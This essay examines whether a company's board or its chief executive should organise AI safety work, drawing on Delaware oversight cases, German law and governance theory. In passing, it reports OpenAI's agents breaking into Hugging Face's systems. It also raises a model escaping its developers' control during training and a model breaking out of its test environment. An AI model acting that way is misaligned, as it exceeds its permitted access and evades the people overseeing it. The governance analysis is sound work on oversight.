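# Should a company's board direct its safety organisation, or leave its structure to the chief executive?

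## What is in dispute, and who does what in a company?

In most large companies, the board of directors appoints the chief executive, who decides how to organise the company. The board judges the results and can dismiss the chief executive. Some people now question whether this arrangement should cover safety work at companies that build the most capable AI systems, because the people who test those systems for dangerous behaviour work under executives who are also under pressure to release them. One view is that the chief executive should organise safety work, just as they organise sales or engineering. The opposing view is that the board should protect safety work from that pressure, or even direct it.

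Suppose the chief executive of an AI company wants to place the safety team under the head of research. The dispute is over whether the chief executive should decide this alone or the board should have a say. Reasonable people could decide either way on the move itself. OpenAI's management made such a move in July 2026, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). But *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) advises companies to separate the managers who take risks from the experts who advise on them, because deadlines and performance targets otherwise tend to take priority. A head of research who also runs safety does both jobs.

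### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. Their main power is to elect the directors. They do so every year at 89% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed American firms, according to a yearly survey of those companies' boards by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2025). The average board in the survey has 10.7 members, of whom 9.2 are independent, meaning they are not employees and have no material tie to management. At 65% of the companies, only one director is not independent. The chief executive also chairs the board at 39% of them.

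The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, publishes principles on the role of a company's board. The board selects the chief executive, monitors their performance and replaces them when necessary. It guides strategy, reviews the annual budget and business plans, and oversees risk management, including specifying how much and what types of risk the company will accept in pursuit of its goals. Some countries divide this work between a supervisory board and a management board of executives, and the OECD intends its principles to apply there too.

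The chief executive and the executives who report to them, together called management, do nearly everything else. They hire people, form and dissolve teams, assign staff and money within the approved budget, and decide what to build and when to sell it.

Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, small groups of directors to whom the full board assigns a subject. Every S&P 500 board has committees for audit, for pay, and for nominations and governance. Other committees vary by industry. Spencer Stuart found a committee for environment, health and safety at 45% of utilities and 43% of energy companies, but at 1% of information-technology companies. Only 11% of S&P 500 boards have a separate risk committee, and most of those are at financial firms, whose regulators require them. A standing board committee on safety is therefore unusual for a technology company, though it would be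 ordinary for a utility.

The same boards met 7.1 times on average in 2025, or about once every seven weeks, and roughly a third of them met five times or fewer. Audit committees met 8.1 times on average. Charles Elson, a governance scholar at the University of Delaware, says in Korn Ferry's *Meeting Less, Talking More?* that five meetings a year is the rule of thumb and one a quarter is the minimum. These figures describe listed companies in all industries, and a private AI developer's board may meet more or less often. Still, a director supervises part-time, and many directors sit on two or three boards at once.

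Between and during those meetings, a board sees largely what management chooses to prepare. Campos and colleagues say that managers at each level of an organisation have an incentive to pass on good news, so senior management may receive only a small fraction of the information that bears on a risk. They do not measure how much is lost. If they are right about this filtering, it happens again between senior management and the board.

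Internal auditors are employees who check a company's controls. The OECD regards it as good practice for them to report to an independent audit committee of the board, which lets them reach the board without going through the chief executive. Much of the argument over AI safety teams is about whether they should have a similar line to the board, and how much further the board's role should go.

Two legal forms complicate this question at AI companies. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that it will pursue alongside profit. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against that benefit and the interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects. A nonprofit parent is an organisation without shareholders that controls a for-profit company, usually through the right to choose its directors. The parent's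 own board is responsible for a stated mission and owes investors no return.

OpenAI put a nonprofit above its for-profit business in 2019. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) attributes the design to early backers' fear that pure profit-seeking would undermine long-term safety. Neither form determines who the safety team reports to. But a nonprofit parent makes "the board" ambiguous, because the parent and the company may each have one. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety and security there, belongs to the parent's board.

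### What a safety organisation does

The safety organisation of an AI company is the teams that test models for dangerous behaviour, build safeguards, study alignment (whether a model pursues what its makers intend) and advise on release. They may belong to different departments. Their work follows the stages of a model's life, and Campos and colleagues describe fairly completely how it should run. Their account is more systematic than the practice they observed at AI companies.

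Most of the work can start before the main training run. Staff write out step by step how a model could contribute to a disaster, for instance by finding software flaws for a criminal group, and estimate how likely each step is. From this they derive paired thresholds, which set how strong a safeguard must be in place if the model reaches a certain level of ability. In the paper's invented example, if a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the company must protect it to a specified security level to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. A developer's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides, is a looser version of the same idea.

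During training, testers repeatedly measure the model against those thresholds, because its abilities change. Others do open-ended red teaming, probing the model for dangers nobody put on the list. If the model crosses a threshold, engineers have to supply the matching safeguard, such as tighter security around the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), filters on what users send and receive, or checks on who the users are. If the safeguard is not good enough, Campos and colleagues want development to stop until it is.

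Some of the work is closer to research. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe the jobs they held at OpenAI until the company dismissed them. Korbak studied whether people can still follow a model's written reasoning well enough to catch misbehaviour, and looked for the cause when this became harder in a new class of models. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Balesni tested models for misalignment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation.

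Someone has to use the test results and the state of the safeguards to recommend releasing, delaying or restricting a model, and someone else has to accept or reject that recommendation. In Campos and colleagues' scheme, senior managers make that decision, a chief risk officer who owns none of the risks advises and challenges them, and the board oversees the managers.

### What "in charge of safety" can mean

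People who argue that a board should be in charge of safety, or that a chief executive already is, may have any of five powers in mind.

One power in dispute is the power to set the structure: which safety teams exist, what they do, and whom they report to. The reporting line matters because it determines who instructs a team, assesses its members and can remove them. Moving the safety team under the head of research is one use of this power.

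Appointing and removing the head of safety is a separate matter. The OECD writes that the board "should select the CEO and may select other key executives", so ordinary governance allows a board to choose its head of safety if that person ranks high enough to count as a key executive. A head of safety who reports to the chief executive plausibly qualifies, but one who reports to the head of research is a level lower and less likely to. The choice of structure therefore affects who is likely to make the appointment.

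Boards routinely review the company's annual budget. But a board can approve a total for research and development without deciding how many people and how much computing power the safety teams get for testing models, and how much goes to training the next model.

Another power is to receive reports. A quarterly summary from the chief executive and a private conversation with the head of safety both count as reporting to the board, but the board may learn quite different things from them. The OECD suggests that companies with large or complex risks consider direct reporting to the board on risk management.

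The last power is to stop a release. It applies to one model at one moment. Its reach needs checking in each case, because a veto over public releases may not cover training runs or use inside the company. Campos and colleagues point out that some dangers, such as a model escaping its developers' control, could arise during training.

A board can have the power to block a release without any power over structure. Firstpost's *Who's the boss?* reported that OpenAI published guidelines in 2023 that let its board block a release even if management considered the model safe. According to The Edge Singapore, a testing team sent a monthly report to an internal advisory group, which sent recommendations to the board and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman and his leadership team then decided, and the board could reverse their decision. Every step concerns a judgement about a particular system.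 A chief executive could move the testing team to another division, replace its head or halve its staff without changing the board's formal veto. The veto might be worth less in practice, since directors judging a release depend on the tests that the team still has enough staff to run.

The reverse is possible too. A board could decide where the safety team sits and who leads it while leaving each release to management.

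The distinction between oversight and direction applies across the five powers. Oversight means receiving information, questioning it and making sure that somebody fixes the problems, without running the work. Direction means deciding a function's structure, staffing, budget or tasks and giving it instructions. If directors learn that the safety team has lost a third of its staff, they can oversee by asking the chief executive for an explanation and a remedy by the next meeting. Ordering twenty new posts and a transfer of the team to a different executive would be direction. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the SSC's role lies in "overseeing risk management". Yet TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* says the same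 committee can approve or reject new models, which goes beyond asking questions. A body can oversee a function in general and still have a binding vote on one type of decision.

The line between board and management is less clear on structure. The OECD says boards should continuously review a company's internal structure to ensure "clear lines of accountability for management", which sounds like overseeing a structure that others designed. But in its passage on reporting and control systems, it has the board set and enforce those lines throughout the organisation. Someone who wants directors to set the safety team's reporting line could cite the second passage, while a chief executive who wants them to stay out of it could cite the first.

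### Four arrangements

Companies could combine these powers in many ways, but four arrangements cover most of what people propose. In arrangement 1, the chief executive makes decisions about safety work as about any other work, and the board judges the chief executive. In arrangement 2, the board also regularly reviews safety through reports from management. In arrangement 3, the board also holds specific powers over the safety function, such as approving the removal of its head. In arrangement 4, the board itself sets the safety function's structure and instructs it. The table gives a typical version of each.

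| Power | 1. Chief executive decides | 2. Board reviews | 3. Board holds set powers | 4. Board directs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the structure | Chief executive | Chief executive | Chief executive, within limits set by the board | Board |
| Appoint and remove the head | Chief executive | Chief executive | Chief executive proposes, board approves | Board |
| Set the safety budget | Chief executive | Chief executive | Chief executive, perhaps above a minimum set by the board | Board |
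| Report to the board | Chief executive, as part of general business | Management, regularly and on safety in particular | Management, and the head of safety directly | Head of safety |
| Stop a release | Chief executive, unless the board reserves a veto | Same | Same | Same |

The bottom row is the same for all four arrangements because a veto over releases can accompany any of them. A board whose only special power over safety is such a veto is still in arrangement 2, however strong the veto looks from outside.

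The view that structure belongs to the chief executive fits arrangements 1 and 2. Arrangement 1 in its pure form is hard to maintain at a company whose main product carries grave risks, because under Delaware law directors are expected to try in good faith to have a system that brings serious risks to their attention. The more defensible version of this view is therefore arrangement 2, with or without a veto. The opposing view covers arrangements 3 and 4, which include quite different proposals. Requiring the board to approve the dismissal of the head of safety places a check on the chief executive, while having the board draw the organisation chart gives part-time directors a piece of the chief executive's job.

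The board's say over moving the safety team to the head of research differs in each arrangement. In arrangement 1, the chief executive makes the move, and the directors may hear of it afterwards. In arrangement 2, the directors can question the move and press the chief executive to reconsider. If that fails, they can only dismiss the chief executive, which is a drastic response to a disagreement about a reporting line. In arrangement 3, the board's say depends on which powers it has reserved. The chief executive might be free to move the team but need the board's consent to replace its head or cut that person's access to the directors. In arrangement 4, the board makes the decision itself.

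## What does the law require of the board, and what may it leave to the chief executive?

Under Delaware law, a board may organise safety work itself or leave it to the chief executive, but directors must have a way of learning about the company's most serious risks. Delaware matters because most of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are incorporated there, and because other jurisdictions widely follow its rules on directors' duties, according to the legal guide *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023). OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware companies.

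### Where the chief executive's power comes from

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a corporation's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". Directors can therefore manage the company themselves, as they often do in a small firm, or have others manage it under their direction. A company can depart from this rule in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state.

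A chief executive has no inherent power over the organisation chart. Section 142, which covers officers, does not mention the post. It requires a company to have enough officers to sign its formal documents, and one of them must keep minutes. Officers' titles and duties come from the bylaws, which are the company's internal rules, or from a board resolution consistent with them. Directors who want a chief safety officer reporting to them can create the office by resolution, define its duties and choose the person. They must first check the bylaws, which may already give the chief executive authority over other officers.

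The board can also delegate work to a committee of directors. Under section 141(c), a committee can exercise nearly all of the board's powers over the business if a board resolution or the bylaws grant them. It cannot change the bylaws or approve matters on which the statute requires a shareholder vote. A safety committee could lawfully do no more than read a quarterly report, or it could hire the safety staff and set their budget. Only the resolution or the bylaws show which powers a particular committee has.

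Few decisions have to go to the board. *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996) lists the acts that directors themselves must authorise: mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. William Allen was then head of the Court of Chancery, where Delaware's company disputes begin. His list ends in "etc.", so he did not mean it to be complete, but it does not include choosing the head of safety, and moving a team from one executive to another is very different from anything on it.

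A board can delegate a great deal to its chief executive. In *Grimes v. Donald*, also from 1996, the Delaware Supreme Court considered a contract that let a chief executive claim a large payment if he believed in good faith that the board was unreasonably interfering with his management. A shareholder argued that the directors had abdicated their duties by agreeing to it. The court disagreed because the contract still let the directors use their powers, even if doing so might be expensive.

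### When a decision turns out badly

Suppose the directors approve transferring the safety team to the head of research, who then cuts back on testing, and a model causes serious harm. Shareholders probably could not recover damages from the directors for that decision. Under the business judgment rule, a court does not hold directors liable for a decision that went wrong if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the outcome.

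The rule concerns how directors decide much more than whether they decide well. Allen wrote that even if a judge thinks a decision "stupid" or "egregious", there is no ground for liability if the directors followed a rational process or were trying in good faith to serve the company. He thought judges and juries poorly equipped to second-guess business decisions, and added that shareholders who wanted better judgement could have elected other directors.

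Directors get this protection whether they draw the safety organisation chart themselves or consider the question and leave the chart to the chief executive, so fear of lawsuits is a weak argument for either arrangement. Directors who never consider the question do not get the same protection. Allen distinguished a bad decision from "unconsidered inaction", and the duty of oversight addresses inaction.

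Section 141(e) also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or board committees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. A board that accepts the chief executive's summary of the safety tests normally has this protection even if it never speaks to the head of safety. The statute therefore gives directors little legal reason to ask for direct contact with the head of safety. Directors would lose this protection if they had grounds to think the summary false, because they would no longer be relying on it in good faith.

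### The duty of oversight, case by case

For decades, Delaware directors could assume that their employees were honest. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), employees had broken antitrust law without the directors' knowledge. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing.

Allen narrowed that ruling in the Caremark case. Caremark was a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Federal law forbade payments for referring patients in public insurance programmes, but Caremark paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of those doctors prescribed its products or sent it patients. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the business, and the two sides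 settled. Allen had to decide whether the settlement was fair, which depended on how strong the claims were.

Allen found the claims against Caremark's directors extremely weak. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an information and reporting system they consider adequate, one that brings timely and accurate information to senior management and the board. They would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" to exercise oversight. Caremark's directors had an internal audit plan, an ethics committee and an outside auditor's report that found no material weaknesses in the company's controls. The settlement added a compliance committee of four directors that would meet at least four times a year. Allen approved the settlement but thought its benefit very modest, since the board already had a working committee on compliance.

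Caremark had also made its chief financial officer its compliance officer. Allen counted the appointment among the steps that seemed meant to strengthen supervision, and he did not object to one executive holding both roles. A head of research who also runs safety is in a comparable position.

Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard. The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit because the directors had set up a reasonable reporting system, even though it had failed to catch the problem. It held that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they have a system and consciously fail to monitor it. In either case, they must know that they are not doing their duty. The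 court also classed such a failure as disloyalty, which matters because a company's certificate can exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

Shareholders had little success under this standard until a listeria outbreak in early 2015 at Blue Bell Creameries, one of America's largest ice cream makers. The company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* (2019), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, reports three deaths linked to the contamination.

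A shareholder claimed that Blue Bell's board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. The directors pointed to sanitation manuals, outside testing and audits, compliance with food regulations, and management's reports on operations. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, reasoning that the shareholder was attacking how well the monitoring worked, when the legal question was whether any existed. The Supreme Court reversed. According to *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, Midpage's summary of the case, the shareholder alleged that the board had no food-safety committee and no procedure for regular reports on food safety, and that its minutes contained no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria.

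The directors relied almost entirely on what management had done. The justices inferred that the board itself might have made no good-faith effort to monitor food safety. *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (Spivey, Phillips and Pryor, 2019) describes this as a food company's "most central consumer safety and legal compliance issue". The justices assumed the allegations were true, as courts do when deciding whether a suit can go ahead, but did not find that they were. The parties later settled for $60 million.

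The Boeing case applied the same reasoning to aircraft. A 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing everyone on board. Morgan Zurn, a judge of the Court of Chancery, allowed the shareholders' claim against the directors to proceed under both parts of the *Stone* test (Zurn 2021, *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig*). On the facts alleged, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board set aside no regular time for it, employees had no channel for bringing safety complaints to the directors, and management decided when to raise safety with them. After the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurances about the aircraft, and Zurn treated that crash as a warning they had ignored.

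Boeing's directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, about 1% of what the 737 Max crashes cost the company. Montgomery (2022), in *Chancery OKs Record $237.5M Boeing 737 Max Damage Deal*, puts that cost at about $22.5 billion and the death toll at 346. Carrier Management reported that the directors did not admit wrongdoing and that up to $29.7 million would go to the shareholders' lawyers. ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 MAX Settlement* quotes the clause under which the directors' insurers, rather than the directors themselves, paid Boeing.

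The other terms of the settlement, which the shareholders' lawyers list in Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, had more to do with structure. Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer and its chief compliance officer would have to report to the board's safety committee. At least three directors would need experience in aerospace, engineering or the oversight of product safety, and the chief executive could no longer chair the board. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for five years to hear employees' safety concerns, but the ombudsperson would report to the chief aerospace safety officer, not to the board. These terms took Boeing some way towards arrangement 3. The parties negotiated them and Zurn did not order any of them, so they are evidence of what shareholders' lawyers thought worth having, but they did not change the legal minimum.

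In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight from directors to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the head of personnel at McDonald's from 2015 until the company dismissed him in 2019, alleging that he had consciously ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. His job was to provide a "safe and respectful workplace", according to McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties*. The judge, Travis Laster, reasoned that directors depend on information from the officers who run the company from day to day. Officers must therefore try in good faith to have information systems in their own areas, which for the chief executive means the whole company, and must deal with warning signs or report them upward.

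The court dismissed the suit that March, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reported. The claim against the directors failed because they had responded to the warnings. Since they faced no serious risk of liability, the board had the right to decide whether the company should sue its former officer.

If these rules apply to an AI company, an officer in charge of safety has a legal duty to pass serious warnings upward, and so does an officer who runs research and oversees the safety team. The ruling may not cover a head of safety who ranks a level lower and is not an officer. Moving the safety team can therefore change who has a clear legal duty to make sure bad news reaches the board.

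### What directors must do, and what they may decide for themselves

Directors must make a good-faith effort to have a board-level system that informs them about the company's central risks. They must also respond to any serious warning they receive.

The design of the system is largely up to the board. Allen called its level of detail a question of business judgment. None of these rulings requires a safety committee, a chief safety officer, a way for the head of safety to report privately to the board, or a safety team separate from research. The courts treated the lack of a committee at Blue Bell and Boeing as evidence that nobody on the board was overseeing safety. The full board could probably have met the same need by regularly putting safety on its agenda, with a proper report and a record of the discussion.

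An AI company could have two hundred safety researchers, a published safety framework and outside testers, and its directors could still be in the same position as Blue Bell's if nothing ensured that the results reached them. Another company could put its safety team under the head of research and meet the standard with a serious quarterly report from management, so arrangement 2 is enough. Directors who learned that a model had broken out of its test environment and did not discuss it would be as much at risk under arrangement 4 as under arrangement 2.

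The duty may not cover every danger that worries AI safety researchers. Allen wanted the reporting system to cover business performance as well as compliance with the law, but he tied liability to losses "caused by non-compliance with applicable legal standards". In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against directors of Citigroup over losses on risky mortgages, mainly because taking a bad business risk is different from allowing the company to break the law. Regulators had long-standing safety rules for ice cream and aircraft, but shareholders would have a harder case over a dangerous ability in an AI model that no law governs. New AI laws are starting to narrow that gap.

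### Why shareholders rarely win

Allen described the claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. The suit belongs to the company, which suffered the loss, so the board ordinarily decides whether to bring it. Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf must first show that at least half of the directors could not consider the suit impartially. In the Blue Bell case, the Court of Chancery found that the shareholder had shown this for one director too few. The Supreme Court disagreed because it also counted a retired executive who owed his long career to the chief executive's family.

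Shareholders also need detailed facts before they can use the court's power to demand evidence. They usually get these facts by asking to inspect company records. According to K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022), such a request made the Boeing claim possible. In March 2025, Delaware limited the right of inspection largely to formal records, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board, so a safety researcher's email raising concerns with a manager is now harder to obtain than a slide shown to the directors.

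The shareholders must also prove bad faith. Allen defended this high standard by arguing that capable people would otherwise refuse to become directors. Few cases get far enough to test it. A claim against Meta directors over users' privacy went to trial in July 2025, but the parties settled on the second day.

Any money recovered goes to the company. Passengers' families, or people whom an AI model has harmed, must bring their own claims under other laws. The duty of oversight protects the public only indirectly, by giving directors a reason to look for problems before they cost the company money.

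### Public benefit corporations and nonprofit parents

The directors of a public benefit corporation have the same power over structure and the same duty of oversight as those of an ordinary corporation. They must also balance profit against the public benefit. This extra duty gives them legal protection when they spend money on safety that shareholders would rather keep, but it does not require them to organise the work in a particular way. Under section 365 of the Delaware statute, a balancing decision satisfies their duties if they are informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could approve it.

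Directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Under Section 367, those suing must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

The law is less settled on what a nonprofit parent's directors must do to oversee a subsidiary, because the oversight cases all concern business corporations. Section 141 applies to nonprofit corporations too, but section 141(j) allows the certificate of incorporation to provide for another way of managing them. A nonprofit has no shareholders to sue its directors, and the state's attorney general is the main outside enforcer of its mission.

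The parent's right to choose the subsidiary's directors does not entitle its board to run the subsidiary, because section 141(a) gives that job to the subsidiary's own board. A committee of the parent's board also cannot act as a committee of the subsidiary's board, since section 141(c) requires committee members to be directors of the company whose powers they use. A nonprofit parent's safety committee therefore needs another legal basis to give binding instructions to the subsidiary's staff. The same people could sit on both boards, or the subsidiary's certificate of incorporation could grant the committee the power. If the certificate grants it, the committee takes on the board's duties along with its powers under section 141(a), to the extent the certificate provides.

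### The German rule

Unlike Delaware law, German law requires a stock corporation to have two boards. The management board runs the company on its own responsibility, and the supervisory board appoints and monitors the management board's members. Nobody may sit on both. Under section 111(4) of the Stock Corporation Act, the company cannot transfer management to the supervisory board, but the articles of association or the supervisory board must specify types of transaction that need the supervisory board's consent. If the supervisory board refuses, the management board can ask the shareholders to approve the transaction, which takes three-quarters of the votes cast.

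The consent requirement lets the supervisory board block a listed step but not order a different one. A list that included closing the safety team or replacing its head would come close to arrangement 3, though lawyers might disagree about whether an internal reorganisation counts as a transaction. The supervisory board can also issue the management board's rules of procedure under section 77(2), and can use them to influence which executive is responsible for safety.

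Delaware and German law differ on arrangement 4. A Delaware board has the ordinary power to order its company to hire twenty more safety testers and to tell them what to test. If a German supervisory board did this, it would be managing the company, which section 111(4) forbids.

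## Why leave the structure of safety work to the chief executive?

Delaware law allows either arrangement, so the choice depends on which works better. The argument for leaving it to the chief executive is roughly that those who know most about a decision should propose it and carry it out. Someone else should approve the biggest decisions and check the results, since executives are mostly risking other people's money. The board does this checking, but it can fairly hold the chief executive responsible only for what the chief executive controls. On this view, the board should choose the chief executive with care, say what results it wants, and let the chief executive decide how to organise the work.

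Economists, lawyers and consultants have defended these steps for organisations in general, but no director or governance practitioner appears to have published the whole argument for an AI company. Chavez comes closest in *The People OpenAI Should Consider for Its New Board*. He blamed Sam Altman's brief removal as chief executive on a boardroom power struggle, and concluded that "chaos ensues" when a board is not aligned with management and investors. But he was writing about who should sit on the board, not who should organise safety work. Applying the argument to safety teams therefore means extending theories beyond the purposes they were developed for.

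### How the theories divide the work

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) set out to explain how organisations survive when the people making the decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences. They divide a decision into four steps: initiating it by making a proposal, ratifying it by choosing which proposals go ahead, implementing it, and monitoring the people involved by measuring and rewarding their performance. They argue that nobody should have exclusive control of all four. Managers initiate and implement, because they have detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. The board ratifies and monitors important decisions, and it hires, dismisses and pays the top managers.

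Under this theory, a chief executive who wants to move the safety team under the head of research may propose the move and carry it out. The theory rules out arrangement 4, in which the board would design the structure itself, but it allows a board vote. In Fama and Jensen's account, directors keep the right to ratify "major policy initiatives" while delegating many smaller approvals. The board's right to vote on the move therefore depends on whether it is major. At a company whose main product carries grave risks, directors could reasonably say that it is.

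Fama and Jensen also gave the board more ways to check on a chief executive than summaries of their theory usually suggest. They expected directors to ask lower-level managers how the top managers were performing, and expected that top managers could effectively lose their jobs only with the board's consent, which would protect those who brought the board information from reprisals. If the head of safety counts as a top manager, this is arrangement 3.

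Fama and Jensen also assumed that several executives would sit on the board and could report on one another. Most large American companies now have only one director who is not independent, so their boards lack that source of information. They were also not very worried about insiders having so much influence, partly because a badly run listed company risks a takeover. A private AI developer does not face that threat in the same way.

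Legal scholars reached a similar division of work in the 1970s. Dent's *The Revolution in Corporate Governance, the Monitoring Board* describes how they gave up the "myth" that directors manage a large listed company. In the new model, executives manage and a board made up mostly of outsiders monitors them. Its best-known advocate, the law professor Melvin Eisenberg, thought that choosing, judging and if necessary replacing the chief executive was the main thing a part-time board could do well. Saylor Academy's *The Board of Directors* quotes the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, which likewise calls selecting the chief executive part of the board's "paramount duty". In the same sentence, the Roundtable also has the board oversee "senior management", so even the chief executives' own association does not limit directors to judging one person.

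John Carver, a consultant in Atlanta, separated the board's decisions from the chief executive's more strictly. His model, Policy Governance, is for any governing board, and Education Week (2005) reported on its use by school boards. The board sets "ends", the results it wants, and "executive limitations", the things the chief executive may not do. The chief executive makes all other decisions about means and is the only employee the board instructs. According to *The Ten Principles of Policy Governance*, directors evaluate the chief executive's performance by continually checking whether he or she interpreted their policies reasonably and whether the data show that the organisation achieved them.

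An AI company's board could use this governance model to influence the structure of safety work without designing it. For example, it might forbid the chief executive to let anyone whose bonus depends on a launch date decide whether an AI model has passed its safety tests. The chief executive could then put the testers in any department, as long as the arrangement respected that limit. Directors could not tell the head of safety to run a particular test. If a law required them to approve something that the governance model would leave to the chief executive, they would put it on a separate "required approvals agenda" and otherwise carry on as before.

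### One person to answer for the results

Carver keeps directors out of decisions about means mainly so that it is clear the chief executive should answer for them. If the board orders the chief executive to keep the safety team separate from research, and the team misses a danger because it saw the model too late, the chief executive can say, with some justice, that the board chose the structure. The directors would then be judging a failure they had helped to cause.

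The argument works well where results arrive regularly, as with sales. Disasters are rare, so going without one is weak evidence that a company is avoiding them well. If a chief executive's decisions raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 5%, the company would still have a 77% chance of going five years without one, compared with 95% under a careful chief executive who kept the chance at 1%. Directors who looked only at outcomes would usually rate the two the same. To distinguish them, directors would have to examine the tests, the staffing and the near misses, which would involve them more closely in safety work than they would be under the simple version of the theory.

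Some board powers over safety blur responsibility more than others. A chief executive who needs the board's consent to dismiss the head of safety still proposes the candidate, sets the team's tasks and answers for the outcome. Companies already let internal auditors report to the board, and the chief executive is still held responsible for the accounts. Blurred responsibility is therefore a strong objection to arrangement 4 but only a slight one to arrangement 3.

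### What part-time directors can know

Directors supervise part-time, while the people who work on a model every day know which tests it nearly failed or which safeguard broke last week. A board that gives orders without this knowledge will often give bad ones.

A board can also lose control of a decision while keeping the right to make it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate (one of their examples is a board and its management) each spend effort finding out which of several projects is best. If the board understands the options, it picks its favourite. If only the manager does, the board accepts the manager's proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse. The manager then has real authority without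 formal authority. If neither understands the options, they do nothing.

Suppose a board has the formal right to decide how its company organises safety work. It understands a given issue with probability 0.2, and the manager does with probability 0.9. The board's choice prevails when the board understands the issue, which happens in 20% of cases. The manager's choice prevails when only the manager understands it, which happens in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. In the remaining 8%, neither understands it.

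Now suppose the directors hire advisers, meet every month and come to understand 60% of the issues. The manager has less reason to work out a proposal, because that effort makes a difference only when the board has no view of its own. This now happens 40% of the time, down from 80%. Suppose the manager's chance of understanding an issue therefore falls to 60%.

| | Light scrutiny | Heavy scrutiny |
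|---|---|---|
| Board understands the issue | 20% | 60% |
| Manager understands the issue | 90% | 60% |
| Board's choice prevails | 20% | 60% |
| Manager's choice prevails | 72% | 24% |
| Nobody is informed | 8% | 16% |

Heavier scrutiny triples the share of decisions that are made as the board prefers, but also doubles the share of issues that nobody understands. The second effect could be serious for a safety team, because a danger that nobody has looked into remains while the company does nothing.

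Whether the board gains overall depends on how closely the manager's aims match its own. Aghion and Tirole measure this with a number between 0 and 1, here called *a*. It is the average value to the board of the manager's favourite option, as a fraction of the value of the board's own favourite. If E is the board's chance of understanding an issue and e is the manager's, the board can expect this fraction of the best possible value, before counting the cost of the directors' time:

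E + (1 − E) × e × a

Light scrutiny gives 0.2 + 0.72*a*, and heavy scrutiny gives 0.6 + 0.24*a*. The two are equal when *a* is about 0.83. If *a* is 0.9, light scrutiny is slightly better, at 0.85 against 0.82. If *a* is 0.5, heavy scrutiny is clearly better, at 0.72 against 0.56. With these numbers, directors should choose light scrutiny only if the chief executive wants nearly the same thing as they do. That may be a fair assumption about sales, but it is harder to make about safety if the chief executive's standing depends on releasing the next model before a competitor does.

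Aghion and Tirole's advice on delegation is also mixed when applied to safety. They expect superiors to keep decisions that affect the whole firm, and to delegate those that matter relatively little to the superior or on which the subordinate can be trusted. By that reasoning, safety would stay with the board. But they also expect superiors to delegate work too new for them to have built up expertise in it, and testing frontier models is new.

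Their result about lost effort applies to work that requires initiative. They contrast it with cases where everyone knows beforehand what counts as misbehaviour, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, and closer monitoring makes people behave better. Safety work includes both kinds. Checking whether the company ran every test in its safety framework is close to an audit, and a board can monitor it closely without discouraging anyone's ideas. Looking for dangers that nobody has identified yet depends on initiative, and a board that kept overruling the people who do it might get less of it.

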